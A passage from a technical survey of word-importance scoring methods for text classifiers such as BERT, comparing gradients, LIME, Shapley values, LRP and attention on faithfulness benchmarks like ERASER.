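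*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses word omission as the reference for judging methods that need less computation. Omission has the advantage of depending only on the classifier's outputs, not on how the network computes them. But like comprehensiveness, it misses words that make each other redundant, and so would any method that agreed with it perfectly.

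### Dividing the prediction among the words

The remaining classic methods compare the full text with a baseline input, or with many reduced texts. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows a straight line from the baseline input x′ to the actual input x and averages the gradients along the way:

score of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

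For text, the baseline is usually a sequence of all-zero embeddings. In the toy example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a + b = 2α. The slope for each word is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5 and each word scores (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5.

The scores add up to the output on the full text minus the output on the baseline, which the previous section called the null difference. This property is called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by computing gradients at a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues use 20 to 300. Comparing the sum of the scores with the null difference helps check whether that is enough. With three points, at α = 1/3, 2/3 and 1, each word in the example would score 0.33, and the total would be 0.67 instead of 1. With a single point at α = 1, the method becomes input times gradient.

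Integrating along other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfies completeness, so completeness alone does not determine how to divide the total. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique, and gives four other sets of conditions that single it out. Such proofs help people choose between methods, but they can't show that dividing the total in half describes what the classifier did.

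DeepLIFT gets a similar result without following a path. It runs the classifier on the text and on the baseline, and compares the two values of every unit in the network. For a unit that transforms a single number x into y, it replaces the gradient with a ratio of differences:

multiplier = Δy / Δx

In the toy classifier, a + b changes from 0 to 2 while the output changes from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT's multiplier is 1/2. Each word raises the sum by 1, so its score is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. In a deep network, DeepLIFT multiplies these multipliers together from the output back to the input. This takes one forward pass for the text, one for the baseline, and one backward pass.

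Multiplying gradients in this way is exact because of the chain rule. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the rule does not generally hold for ratios of differences, which DeepLIFT uses instead of gradients. Two networks with identical outputs can therefore receive different DeepLIFT scores, which is a drawback if the aim is to explain the function rather than its implementation.

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one text. It removes random sets of words, runs the classifier on each reduced text, and fits a linear model to the outputs:

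g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if absent, and φᵢ is the word's score. The fit minimises the weighted sum of squared differences between g and the classifier's output, usually with a penalty that keeps the model simple. The method needs one forward pass per reduced text.

The toy classifier has only four possible combinations of words. If they all count equally and there is no penalty, the fit is as follows:

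| Words present | Classifier's output | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 |
| "dull" | 1 | 0.75 |
| "boring" | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 1 | 1.25 |

The score for "dull" is the average output with the word minus the average without it, (1 + 1)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The score for "boring" is the same. The linear model is wrong by 0.25 in every row because it adds 0.5 for each word, while the actual output reaches 1 with either word and stays at 1 when the other is added.

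The scores of 0.5 depend on weighting all the texts equally, but LIME normally gives more weight to texts that are close to the original. If the text with both words has a weight of 1, each text with only one of them has 0.5 and the text with neither has 0.1, the scores fall to 0.2 each. If the text with neither word has no weight, the scores are zero, as with word omission.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time and recording how much the output rises when a given word arrives. The word's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

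φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other words, v(S) is the output when only those words are present, and |S| is the number of words in S. The factorials give the probability that exactly the words in S arrive before word i. In the example, "dull" adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, so its value is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every subset of the words. This takes 8,192 forward passes for the film review and 262,144 for an 18-word SST sentence, so researchers usually sample subsets instead. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, fits the same kind of regression as LIME, but without the penalty and with weights chosen so that the scores would be exactly the Shapley values if it used every subset.

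Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different scores for the same input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input along the whole line from the baseline to the inputs and so determines the output. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because whichever is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. The researchers call the preference for one result "somewhat subjective".

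### Relevance propagation for transformers

Newer work extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT. LRP starts with the classifier's output, called "relevance", and distributes it backwards through the network one layer at a time. In principle, the total relevance stays the same in every layer.

The difficulty is deciding how to divide relevance at each kind of operation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation layers as the main reasons why simple gradient methods give unreliable scores. Its solution was to treat the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes back through the value vectors. Achtibat and colleagues instead distribute relevance through the attention weights as well. Their method, AttnLRP, uses these rules:

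- In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum.
- For a function of a single number, such as ReLU, all the relevance goes to that number.
- When the network multiplies two numbers, each receives half.
- For the softmax in the attention layer, input xᵢ receives xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢ ΣⱼRⱼ), where sᵢ is the softmax output and Rᵢ is the relevance of that output.
- Normalisation layers leave the relevance unchanged.

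The softmax rule does not preserve the total relevance exactly. Softmax produces positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero, and Achtibat and colleagues treat this part of the output as a constant that absorbs some of the relevance.

AttnLRP takes one forward and one backward pass, and a version that saves memory takes one more forward pass. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP is equivalent to input times gradient on a modified network. The modified network produces the same outputs but treats certain terms as constants during the backward pass. On BERT, this implementation was nearly twice as fast as the original one.

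Relevance propagation depends on how the programmer writes the function. If the toy classifier computes min(1, a + b) in a single step, the output's relevance of 1 goes back to the sum, and each word receives 0.5. But the same function can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). The ReLU term is then zero for the example text, so the constant 1 absorbs all the relevance and both words score 0.

You et al. prove that AttnLRP's rule for products has this problem too. Their example is 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Computed as (2 × 3) × 4, the inputs receive relevance of 6, 6 and 12. Computed as 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output by 24 either way. In standard attention, the softmax between the two products prevents such free regrouping, so it is less clear how much this matters for BERT.

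Later versions extend the rules. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also assigns relevance to the signals that encode word order, which earlier rules leave out. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which reduces the need to write new code for every network design by working on the graph of basic operations that deep-learning software records during a forward pass.

### What the scores measure

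These methods disagree partly because they measure different things. Gradients measure local sensitivity, the effect of a very small change in the input. Word omission measures the effect of removing only that word. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values measure a word's share of the total difference in the model's output between the text and a baseline. LIME measures a word's average effect over many versions of the text with some words removed.

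For the saturated classifier, a small change has no effect, neither word is necessary, and the two words together account for the whole output. The zeros and halves are therefore all correct. The results are different for a classifier that needs both "not" and "good", with the output max(0, a + b − 1), where a and b now stand for these two words:

| Method | Passes for n words | Score of "dull" and of "boring" | Score of "not" and of "good" |
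|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 | 1 |
| Word omission | n + 1 forward | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 1 forward per reduced text | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ forward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0 or 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |

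When the classifier needs both words, gradients and word omission give each word full credit, so the scores sum to 2 even though the output is only 1. Methods that divide the output between the words give each word half, just as they do when either word alone is enough, so their scores can't distinguish the two cases.

Sarpong and Commey classify scoring methods by their mathematical ingredients. Their taxonomy has a Shapley family, a path family that includes integrated gradients, a gradient and backpropagation family that includes DeepLIFT and LRP, and a perturbation family that includes word omission and LIME. (A further group produces heat maps for images.) They trace the differences between methods to five choices:

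- what the output would be if only some of the words were present
- which baseline to compare with
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input
- which reduced texts to sample
- which quantity to preserve while going back through the network

Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement between two methods is informative about the classifier only if the methods share these choices. They cite an earlier study of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such low agreement does not show that any of the methods is wrong.

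But a score can be a correct measurement and still be useless for extracting a rationale. If "dull" and "boring" both score zero, they tie with "film", and the choice of rationale becomes arbitrary. Scores of one half for each are clearly better for this purpose. Approximation error also causes some of the disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey recommend two steps before reporting a real disagreement: checking that both methods score the same output and use the same units of text and baseline, then repeating the calculation with more samples or steps.

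### Choices behind a method's name

Even "integrated gradients" or "attention" can refer to several procedures. Integrated gradients, for example, depends on the choice of baseline. For the "not" and "good" classifier, it gives each word 0.5 if the baseline contains neither word. If the baseline contains "not", it gives "good" the full 1 and "not" 0. Arras and colleagues warn that an all-zero baseline may not be the best choice, and that there is no criterion for finding a better one without known correct scores. Word omission and LIME involve a similar choice between deleting a word, replacing it with a mask token and setting its embedding to zero.

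Researchers can score either the probability or the logit, which is the number the classifier computes for a class before applying softmax. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. Scoring this difference instead of the probability leaves the rankings from gradients and word omission unchanged, but it can change the ranking from integrated gradients because softmax alters how much each part of the integration path contributes.

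Gradient methods produce a number for every dimension of a word's embedding, and the programmer has to combine these into one score. Suppose one word has values of 0.3 and −0.3 and another has 0.1 and 0.1. Adding them up gives 0 and 0.2, so the second word ranks higher. The Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gives 0.42 and 0.14, so the first word ranks higher. Chan and colleagues treat the mean and the norm as separate versions of each gradient method. Using the norm also removes the completeness property of integrated gradients, which means that the word scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline.

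The way a gradient is turned into a token's score can make a large difference. Arras and colleagues had models choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scored tokens. For the smaller BERT, the subject was among them in 78% of sentences when they took a norm of the gradient, but in only 29% when they multiplied the gradient by the embedding and summed the products. For a small Llama 3 model, the figures were 28% and 37%, so neither version is reliably better.

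BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into pieces, whose scores must then be combined into one score per word. If "boring" were split into two pieces scoring 0.20 and 0.15, and "dull" scored 0.30, adding the pieces' scores would rank "boring" above "dull", while taking their mean or maximum would rank it below. Addition is the natural choice for methods that divide a total among the pieces, though it tends to favour words with many pieces.

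There are even more ways to score words with attention. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own table of weights. A scoring method can use a single layer, average over heads, or combine the layers by multiplying their tables, which is called attention rollout. For rollout, You et al. multiply the attention tables directly, while Sarpong and Commey first average each table with an identity matrix to account for the part of a token's vector that bypasses the attention layer.

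LIME's scores depend on how many samples it draws. If it removes each word with a probability of one half, a quarter of samples on average will lack both "dull" and "boring", and only those samples change the toy classifier's output. With five samples, there is a 24% chance of drawing none of them, in which case every word scores zero. With ten samples, the chance is still 6%. Longer texts need many more samples, because a linear model for a 305-word passage has 306 parameters to estimate.

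Scores may be signed or absolute. In the film review, "drags" might score −0.25 because it lowers the probability of "positive". The top three words are "superb", "moved" and "acting" by signed score, but "superb", "drags" and "moved" by absolute score. Absolute scores rank words by the size of their effect in either direction, so the rationale can include evidence against the prediction. A norm has the same effect because it is never negative.

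Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. But reporting them doesn't make a comparison fair if researchers tune only one of the methods. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), a study of models for biological data, used a faithfulness test to compare LRP with other methods and then used the same test to select LRP's rules for each network. Achtibat and colleagues also tuned several of the methods they compared with AttnLRP, so a poor result is less likely to be due to a poor setting.

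## Which scoring methods give the more faithful rationales

No scoring method has given the most faithful rationales in every comparison. Attention weights alone usually do badly, but they do much better when multiplied by their gradients. LIME came first in one large comparison and well behind gradients in another.

### The dispute over attention

By 2019, NLP papers often showed a text coloured by its attention weights and treated the darkest words as the reason for the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested this practice on classifiers built from a BiLSTM, a network that reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, which the classifier uses to make its prediction.

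If attention weights show which words matter, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with gradients using Kendall's coefficient. The average correlation was about 0.4 on SST and about 0.1 on classifying posts as hockey or baseball. Agreement with word omission was similarly weak, although gradients and word omission generally agreed much better with each other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, agreement between attention and gradients rose to 0.69 on SST and about 0.65 on the sports posts.

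Jain and Wallace then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often had little effect on the output, even when one word had a large weight. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was", but the prediction was almost the same. Predicting diabetes from hospital notes was an exception. Shuffling the weights there changed the positive predictions a lot, probably because a few words in the notes are strong evidence of the disease.

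This is probably because the BiLSTM, like BERT, mixes information between words. If the vector at "was" contains much of the information from "waste", moving weight from one to the other has little effect, and neither set of weights reliably identifies the word responsible.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer, not how those vectors relate to the words. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one and reran the final layer. Their classifiers sorted reviews and online questions into five or ten classes.

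In one group of models, the final attention layer weighted whole sentences. For 84 to 90% of texts, neither removing the highest weight nor removing a random one changed the predicted class. When only one removal changed the class, it was usually the removal of the highest weight, so attention contained some information about importance.

Serrano and Smith also removed attention weights in order until the predicted class changed. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words, ordering the weights by gradient took fewer removals than ordering them by size for more than half of the texts. Ordering them by the product of weight and gradient often did slightly better still. In models without this mixing, ordering by size did about as well as ordering by gradient, or better.

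In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the tests with alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real model uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. They succeeded, but the weights differed less from the originals than in Jain and Wallace's tests. On IMDb film reviews, one such model had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, and its weights differed from the original ones by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69.

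They also checked whether attention improved the classifiers' performance. On AG News, the F1 score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 when all words had equal weights. This classifier hardly needs attention, so shuffling its attention weights is weak evidence about attention in general.

Another test gave the weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately and averages the results using those weights:

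| Source of the weights | F1 on IMDb | F1 on diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Original BiLSTM | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Learned by the simple classifier itself | 0.888 | 0.699 |
| Equal for all words | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Model trained to have different attention | 0.700 | 0.503 |

The original weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. But this doesn't show that the BiLSTM relied on those words, because another classifier can benefit from words the BiLSTM ignored.

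The alternative models are also weaker evidence against attention than they seem. They show that two models can make the same predictions with different attention weights. This makes the original weights unfaithful only if models with the same predictions reason in the same way, a doubtful assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg noted. Attention's weak agreement with other measures and its poor results when Serrano and Smith removed weights are better evidence against it.

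By the end, the two sides nearly agreed. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, but they advised caution to anyone seeking the one faithful explanation of a prediction. The dispute left open how attention behaves in BERT because, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, it mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, while transformers have many.

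### LIME ahead in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, simple gradients and LIME with random scores on all seven ERASER datasets. Their classifier passes BERT's vectors through an LSTM and then one attention layer, so "attention" here means the weights of this extra layer, not those inside BERT. For the two datasets with the longest texts, they used fixed word vectors instead of BERT. These are the results for four of the datasets, using the raw measures averaged over five rationale lengths:

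| Dataset | Measure | LIME | Gradients | Attention | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Movie Reviews | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.112 | 0.097 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| FEVER | Sufficiency | 0.014 | 0.136 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| MultiRC | Comprehensiveness | 0.213 | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.029 |
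| MultiRC | Sufficiency | −0.079 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.081 |
| E-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |
| E-SNLI | Sufficiency | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.583 | 0.487 |

LIME was best on both measures in six of the seven datasets. Gradients were best on both in the seventh, the full-article version of Evidence Inference. The classifier's macro F1 score there was only 0.43, and removing words hardly affected its confidence, whichever method selected them.

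Attention did poorly. On E-SNLI, keeping only the words with the most attention lowered the classifier's confidence more than keeping random words. On FEVER, attention and random scores had the same sufficiency, which measures how well the selected words support the prediction by themselves. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness in every dataset, but attention had slightly better sufficiency on Movie Reviews, FEVER and MultiRC.

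Attention's rationales agreed best with human-marked ones in five of the seven datasets, although attention was one of the less faithful scoring methods by these measures. A developer who chose a method by how sensible its rationales looked would therefore often have chosen attention.

Part of LIME's lead may come from the test, and the lead might be smaller on a test that doesn't remove words. LIME's scores are based on the classifier's outputs for texts with words missing, and so are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The result is still informative, because LIME predicts the effect of removals from a limited sample.

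### Gradients ahead of LIME

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, got a very different result. They masked 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the tokens, starting with the highest-scored, and measured the classifier's macro F1 score at each step. The area under the resulting curve is small if the classifier starts to fail early, so lower is better. They trained five copies of each classifier from different random starting points and averaged the results. For BERT, these were as follows:

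| Scoring method | E-SNLI | Movie Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, norm | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 |
| Gradient, norm | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 |
| Word omission | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 |
| Random | 56.05 | 49.26 | 56.45 |

Gradients combined with a norm beat LIME on all three datasets. On Movie Reviews, however, the best method beat random scores by only 0.21 points, and its results had a standard deviation of about 9 across copies of the classifier. LIME, word omission and Shapley values did worse than random scores on that dataset.

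Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are best for every task and type of model they studied. They base this on an average over five properties, including agreement with human-marked words. In their results for BERT, gradient methods are best on faithfulness alone for two of the three datasets.

These results conflict most with ERASER's on E-SNLI, which both studies used. In ERASER, LIME's comprehensiveness was more than twice that of gradients, but here LIME was 11 points worse than the best gradient method. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

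The most likely cause is how the researchers turned gradients into word scores. On E-SNLI, input times gradient scored 37.05 with a norm and 56.98 with a mean, although the gradients were the same. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that averaging hundreds of values smooths out the differences between words. The choice between a norm and a mean can therefore determine whether gradient methods beat LIME.

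LIME's settings probably matter too. Its results on E-SNLI had a standard deviation of 10.8, compared with 2.3 for the best gradient method. Some of this variation may come from LIME's random sampling. More samples might help, especially with film reviews of over 800 tokens, but LIME already needed roughly 750 times as much computation as simple gradients on those reviews.

The tests also measure different things. ERASER's measures mostly depend on the top 20% of words, while masking up to 100% of a text also tests the order of the less important ones. ERASER measures falls in probability, whereas the F1 score depends only on the predicted labels. Atanasova and colleagues also calculated the F1 score from the true labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg advise against. Finally, ERASER's classifier had an LSTM and an attention layer on top of BERT. Neither study changed these factors one at a time,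 so how much each contributes is unknown.

### Attention multiplied by gradients

In 2021, Chrysostomou and Aletras tried two ways of making attention more faithful through training. One learns a context-independent weight for each word and multiplies the word's attention by it. The other trains BERT to give more attention to words that a keyword-finding algorithm has already selected. Both improved faithfulness in their tests on five datasets, but both change the classifier, so they don't help explain one that is already in use.

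Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient, often called scaled attention, requires no retraining. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) compared scaled attention with plain attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and random scores. They trained BERT separately on six review datasets: SST, IMDb, Yelp, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. They tested each classifier on its own dataset and two others, giving 18 combinations of training and test data.

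Scaled attention had the best sufficiency and comprehensiveness in all 18 cases. On SST, for example, its comprehensiveness was 0.39, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the other four methods and 0.19 for random scores. Both measures are normalised so that higher is better, and averaged over rationales of 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the text.

Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected rationales to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews. Instead, the scores often rose:

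| Trained on | Tested on | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, random | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | SST | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| SST | IMDb | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Yelp | SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Instruments | Instruments | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
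| Instruments | Pantry | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.27 |

A rise in sufficiency can be misleading, as the Yelp classifier shows. When it was tested on SST sentences instead of Yelp reviews, the sufficiency of scaled attention rose from 0.32 to 0.45. But the sufficiency of random scores rose more, from 0.23 to 0.41, so scaled attention's advantage over random shrank from 0.09 to 0.04. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random scores, and trusting it more the larger the gap.

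This is good advice, though random scores don't account for every rise. When the SST classifier was tested on IMDb reviews, scaled attention's advantage over random scores in comprehensiveness grew from 0.20 to 0.31. Datasets also differ in text length and in how much redundant evidence they contain, so even the gap above random doesn't purely measure how well a scoring method works on unfamiliar text.

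DeepLIFT did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness in 7 of the 18 combinations and on sufficiency in 5. It also did worse on familiar text. For the pantry classifier on pantry reviews, its comprehensiveness was 0.15, against 0.20 for random scores.

DeepLIFT did well when Chrysostomou and Aletras used the rationales to train new classifiers. On pantry reviews, a classifier trained and tested on DeepLIFT's top 20% of words had an F1 score of 67.2, compared with 67.3 for scaled attention. Using full reviews gave 70.2, while using input times gradient gave only 48.6. DeepLIFT had evidently found words that indicate the sentiment, even though removing them had little effect on the original classifier. Across all the combinations, faithfulness scores did not reliably predict how well the new classifiers would do.

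Scaled attention's success fits Serrano and Smith's finding that attention weights and gradients together are usually better than weights alone. It also makes sense because their product estimates the effect of ignoring a word, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. But scaled attention's 18 wins don't show that it would have beaten LIME, because this study did not include LIME, and neither ERASER nor the study by Atanasova and colleagues included scaled attention.

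### Preferences for certain words and positions

A scoring method might also favour certain words or positions regardless of what the classifier does. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences in BERT and ModernBERT, a newer encoder that represents word order differently. They trained both on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so over many sequences an unbiased method should be equally likely to give its highest score to a token at any position.

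Kamp and colleagues found that the spread was uneven, and measured its departure from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, simple gradients had a position preference of 0.39 to 0.53 on the three artificial datasets, while the average over six methods was 0.21 to 0.31. Integrated gradients and LIME were mostly more even. The newer ModernBERT had less position preference than BERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but more preference for particular tokens in 15 of 18.

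Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal any of this. In the dataset where Kamp and colleagues checked them, both were close to zero for every method, because removing tokens hardly affects a classifier that has learned nothing. Good faithfulness scores on such a classifier would be meaningless, including the near-zero sufficiency, which looks like a good score.

The researchers also trained the models to recognise statements about cause and effect, and both did so almost perfectly. Each text combined three sentences of the same class, and the dataset contained all six orders. If order didn't matter, the top-scored word would fall in each position a third of the time. For BERT, it fell somewhat more often in the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT, the spread was more even overall, though not for every method. In texts with causal statements,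 it deviated from an even spread by 0.11 for a version of SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and by 0.01 for LIME.

In the artificial data, the method with the most unusual position preferences was always also furthest from an even spread. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an outlying explanation is more likely to be wrong. Being an outlier may be a useful warning sign, but it doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because a network trained on random labels may really be more sensitive to the first token. In that case, the gradients would correctly reflect this sensitivity.

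Evidence on whether larger models have more faithful explanations is mixed. Kamp and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. Zhou and colleagues compared Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters, with a RoBERTa model with 355 million. They found no clear effect of size on faithfulness, and the results depended strongly on the dataset and scoring method. Heyen and colleagues applied LIME to four sizes of one encoder and found that the explanations became more faithful as the model grew, but comprehensiveness scores were not consistent with the other measures.

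### Differences between women and men

An average can hide differences between groups of texts. In *Gender Bias in Explainability*, Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025) compared explanations for texts about women and men. They tested six scoring methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on GPT-2 and four BERT-family models. Most of their data consisted of pairs of texts that differed only in words such as "she" and "he". The classifiers had to identify the gender or decide whether a sentence expressed a stereotype. Another dataset described criminal defendants, and the classifiers had to predict whether they would reoffend.

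Of 5,040 comparisons, 72.4% showed a statistically significant difference between the genders, and 54.8% showed one of at least modest size. These totals also include measures of how complex and stable the explanations are. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness alone, the difference was significant in 71.5% of runs on the stereotype data and 63% on the defendant data. With the "soft" versions of these two measures, it was significant in under 20% of runs on the stereotype data and under 40% on the defendant data.

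Differences between genders appeared with every scoring method. Across all the measures, the share of comparisons with at least a modest difference ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for a version of it that multiplies the scores by the input. For a given model, the faithfulness measures often gave better results for the same gender regardless of the scoring method. The researchers take this as a sign that the model largely determines which gender gets the better results.

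Dhaini and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the scoring methods contribute to the differences, mainly because the differences persisted in models they trained from scratch on balanced pairs of sentences. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a classifier's default prediction can produce the same pattern. Suppose a classifier gives "male" a probability of 0.9 when a sentence has no gendered words, and gives the correct gender a probability of 1 when it has one. Removing "he" then lowers the probability of "male" from 1 to 0.9, while removing "she" lowers the probability of "female" from 1 to 0.1. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.1 for the first sentence and 0.9 for the second, although both rationales are exactly right.

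Balanced training data doesn't rule out this explanation, since the classifier never learns what to predict for a sentence without gendered words. Comparing each group with random scores and with the baseline input would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, a method that looks faithful on average may be less faithful for some of the people it affects.

### What depends on the dataset, model and measure

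The four comparisons that ranked methods by removing or masking parts of the input have different winners, partly because they had different entrants:

| Study | Classifiers | Leading method | Some methods it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serrano and Smith | Older networks with an attention layer | Attention times gradient | LIME, integrated gradients |
| DeYoung and colleagues | Mostly BERT with an LSTM and attention layer | LIME | Scaled attention, integrated gradients |
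| Atanasova and colleagues | BERT and two older networks | Gradients with a norm | Attention, integrated gradients |
| Chrysostomou and Aletras | BERT | Scaled attention | LIME, Shapley values |

The most consistent result is that plain attention is a poor choice for classifiers that mix information between words. It usually contains some information about importance, but another method did better on most tests in all three studies that included it. Multiplying attention by its gradient is probably the best-supported improvement. It helped in both the older networks and BERT, and it adds little computation.

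The other results depend on the dataset, the measure and the model. The same gradient method clearly beat random scores on E-SNLI but did not beat them on film reviews. Attention came close to LIME on Movie Reviews when measured by sufficiency, but not by comprehensiveness. ModernBERT reduced one kind of preference in the scores but increased another.

A published ranking is therefore a reasonable way to choose which scoring methods to try on a new classifier, but not to decide which is best for it. Someone with a BERT-like model could start with scaled attention, gradients with a norm and, if the texts are short enough, LIME. They should then test each method on their own data against random scores. If none clearly beats random, the choice hardly matters, and it would be better not to present any of the rationales as the reason for a prediction.

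## Rationale type and length: separate words or one span

Turning a scoring method's word scores into a rationale requires deciding how many words to keep and whether they must be adjacent. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, predictions from unbroken spans and from scattered words were about equally accurate, but people usually found the spans easier to read.

### Top-k and contiguous rationales

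Top-k rationales (the k highest-scored words) and contiguous ones (the highest-scoring span of k words) can differ a lot. Suppose that k is 2 and a text has eight words with these scores:

| Word | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The top-k rationale is words 3 and 8, whose scores total 1.7. The contiguous rationale is words 3 and 4, whose scores total 1.0, because no other neighbouring pair totals more than 0.9. The contiguous rationale includes a low-scoring word and leaves out the word with the second-highest score.

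A span of k words is also a set of k words, so its total score can never exceed the top-k total. The restriction to spans is severe even for short texts, since a 20-word text has 4,845 sets of four words but only 17 four-word spans. But a lower total doesn't necessarily mean a less faithful rationale, because adding up scores treats the words as independent. If a classifier relies on "not good" as a phrase, a span may preserve that better than two high-scored words from different sentences. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness could therefore favour either type in post hoc rationales.

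### Whole sentences

Some systems select sentences instead of words. People also marked sentences in most of the ERASER datasets, although DeYoung and colleagues note that the Movie Reviews marks are shorter spans. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) mentions earlier work that selected whole paragraphs.

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a classifier that bases each prediction on a single sentence and needs no human-marked rationales. BERT reads each sentence separately, along with any question or claim, and scores each class. The sentence with the highest score for any class becomes the rationale, and that class becomes the prediction. During training, sentences with higher scores count more towards the total error, so the classifier learns to give high scores to sentences that lead to the right answer.

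| Dataset | F1, BERT with full text | F1, best single sentence | F1, agreement with human-marked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 79.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 | 65.2 | 21.4 |
| Movie Reviews | 90.1 | 53.3 | 40.4 |

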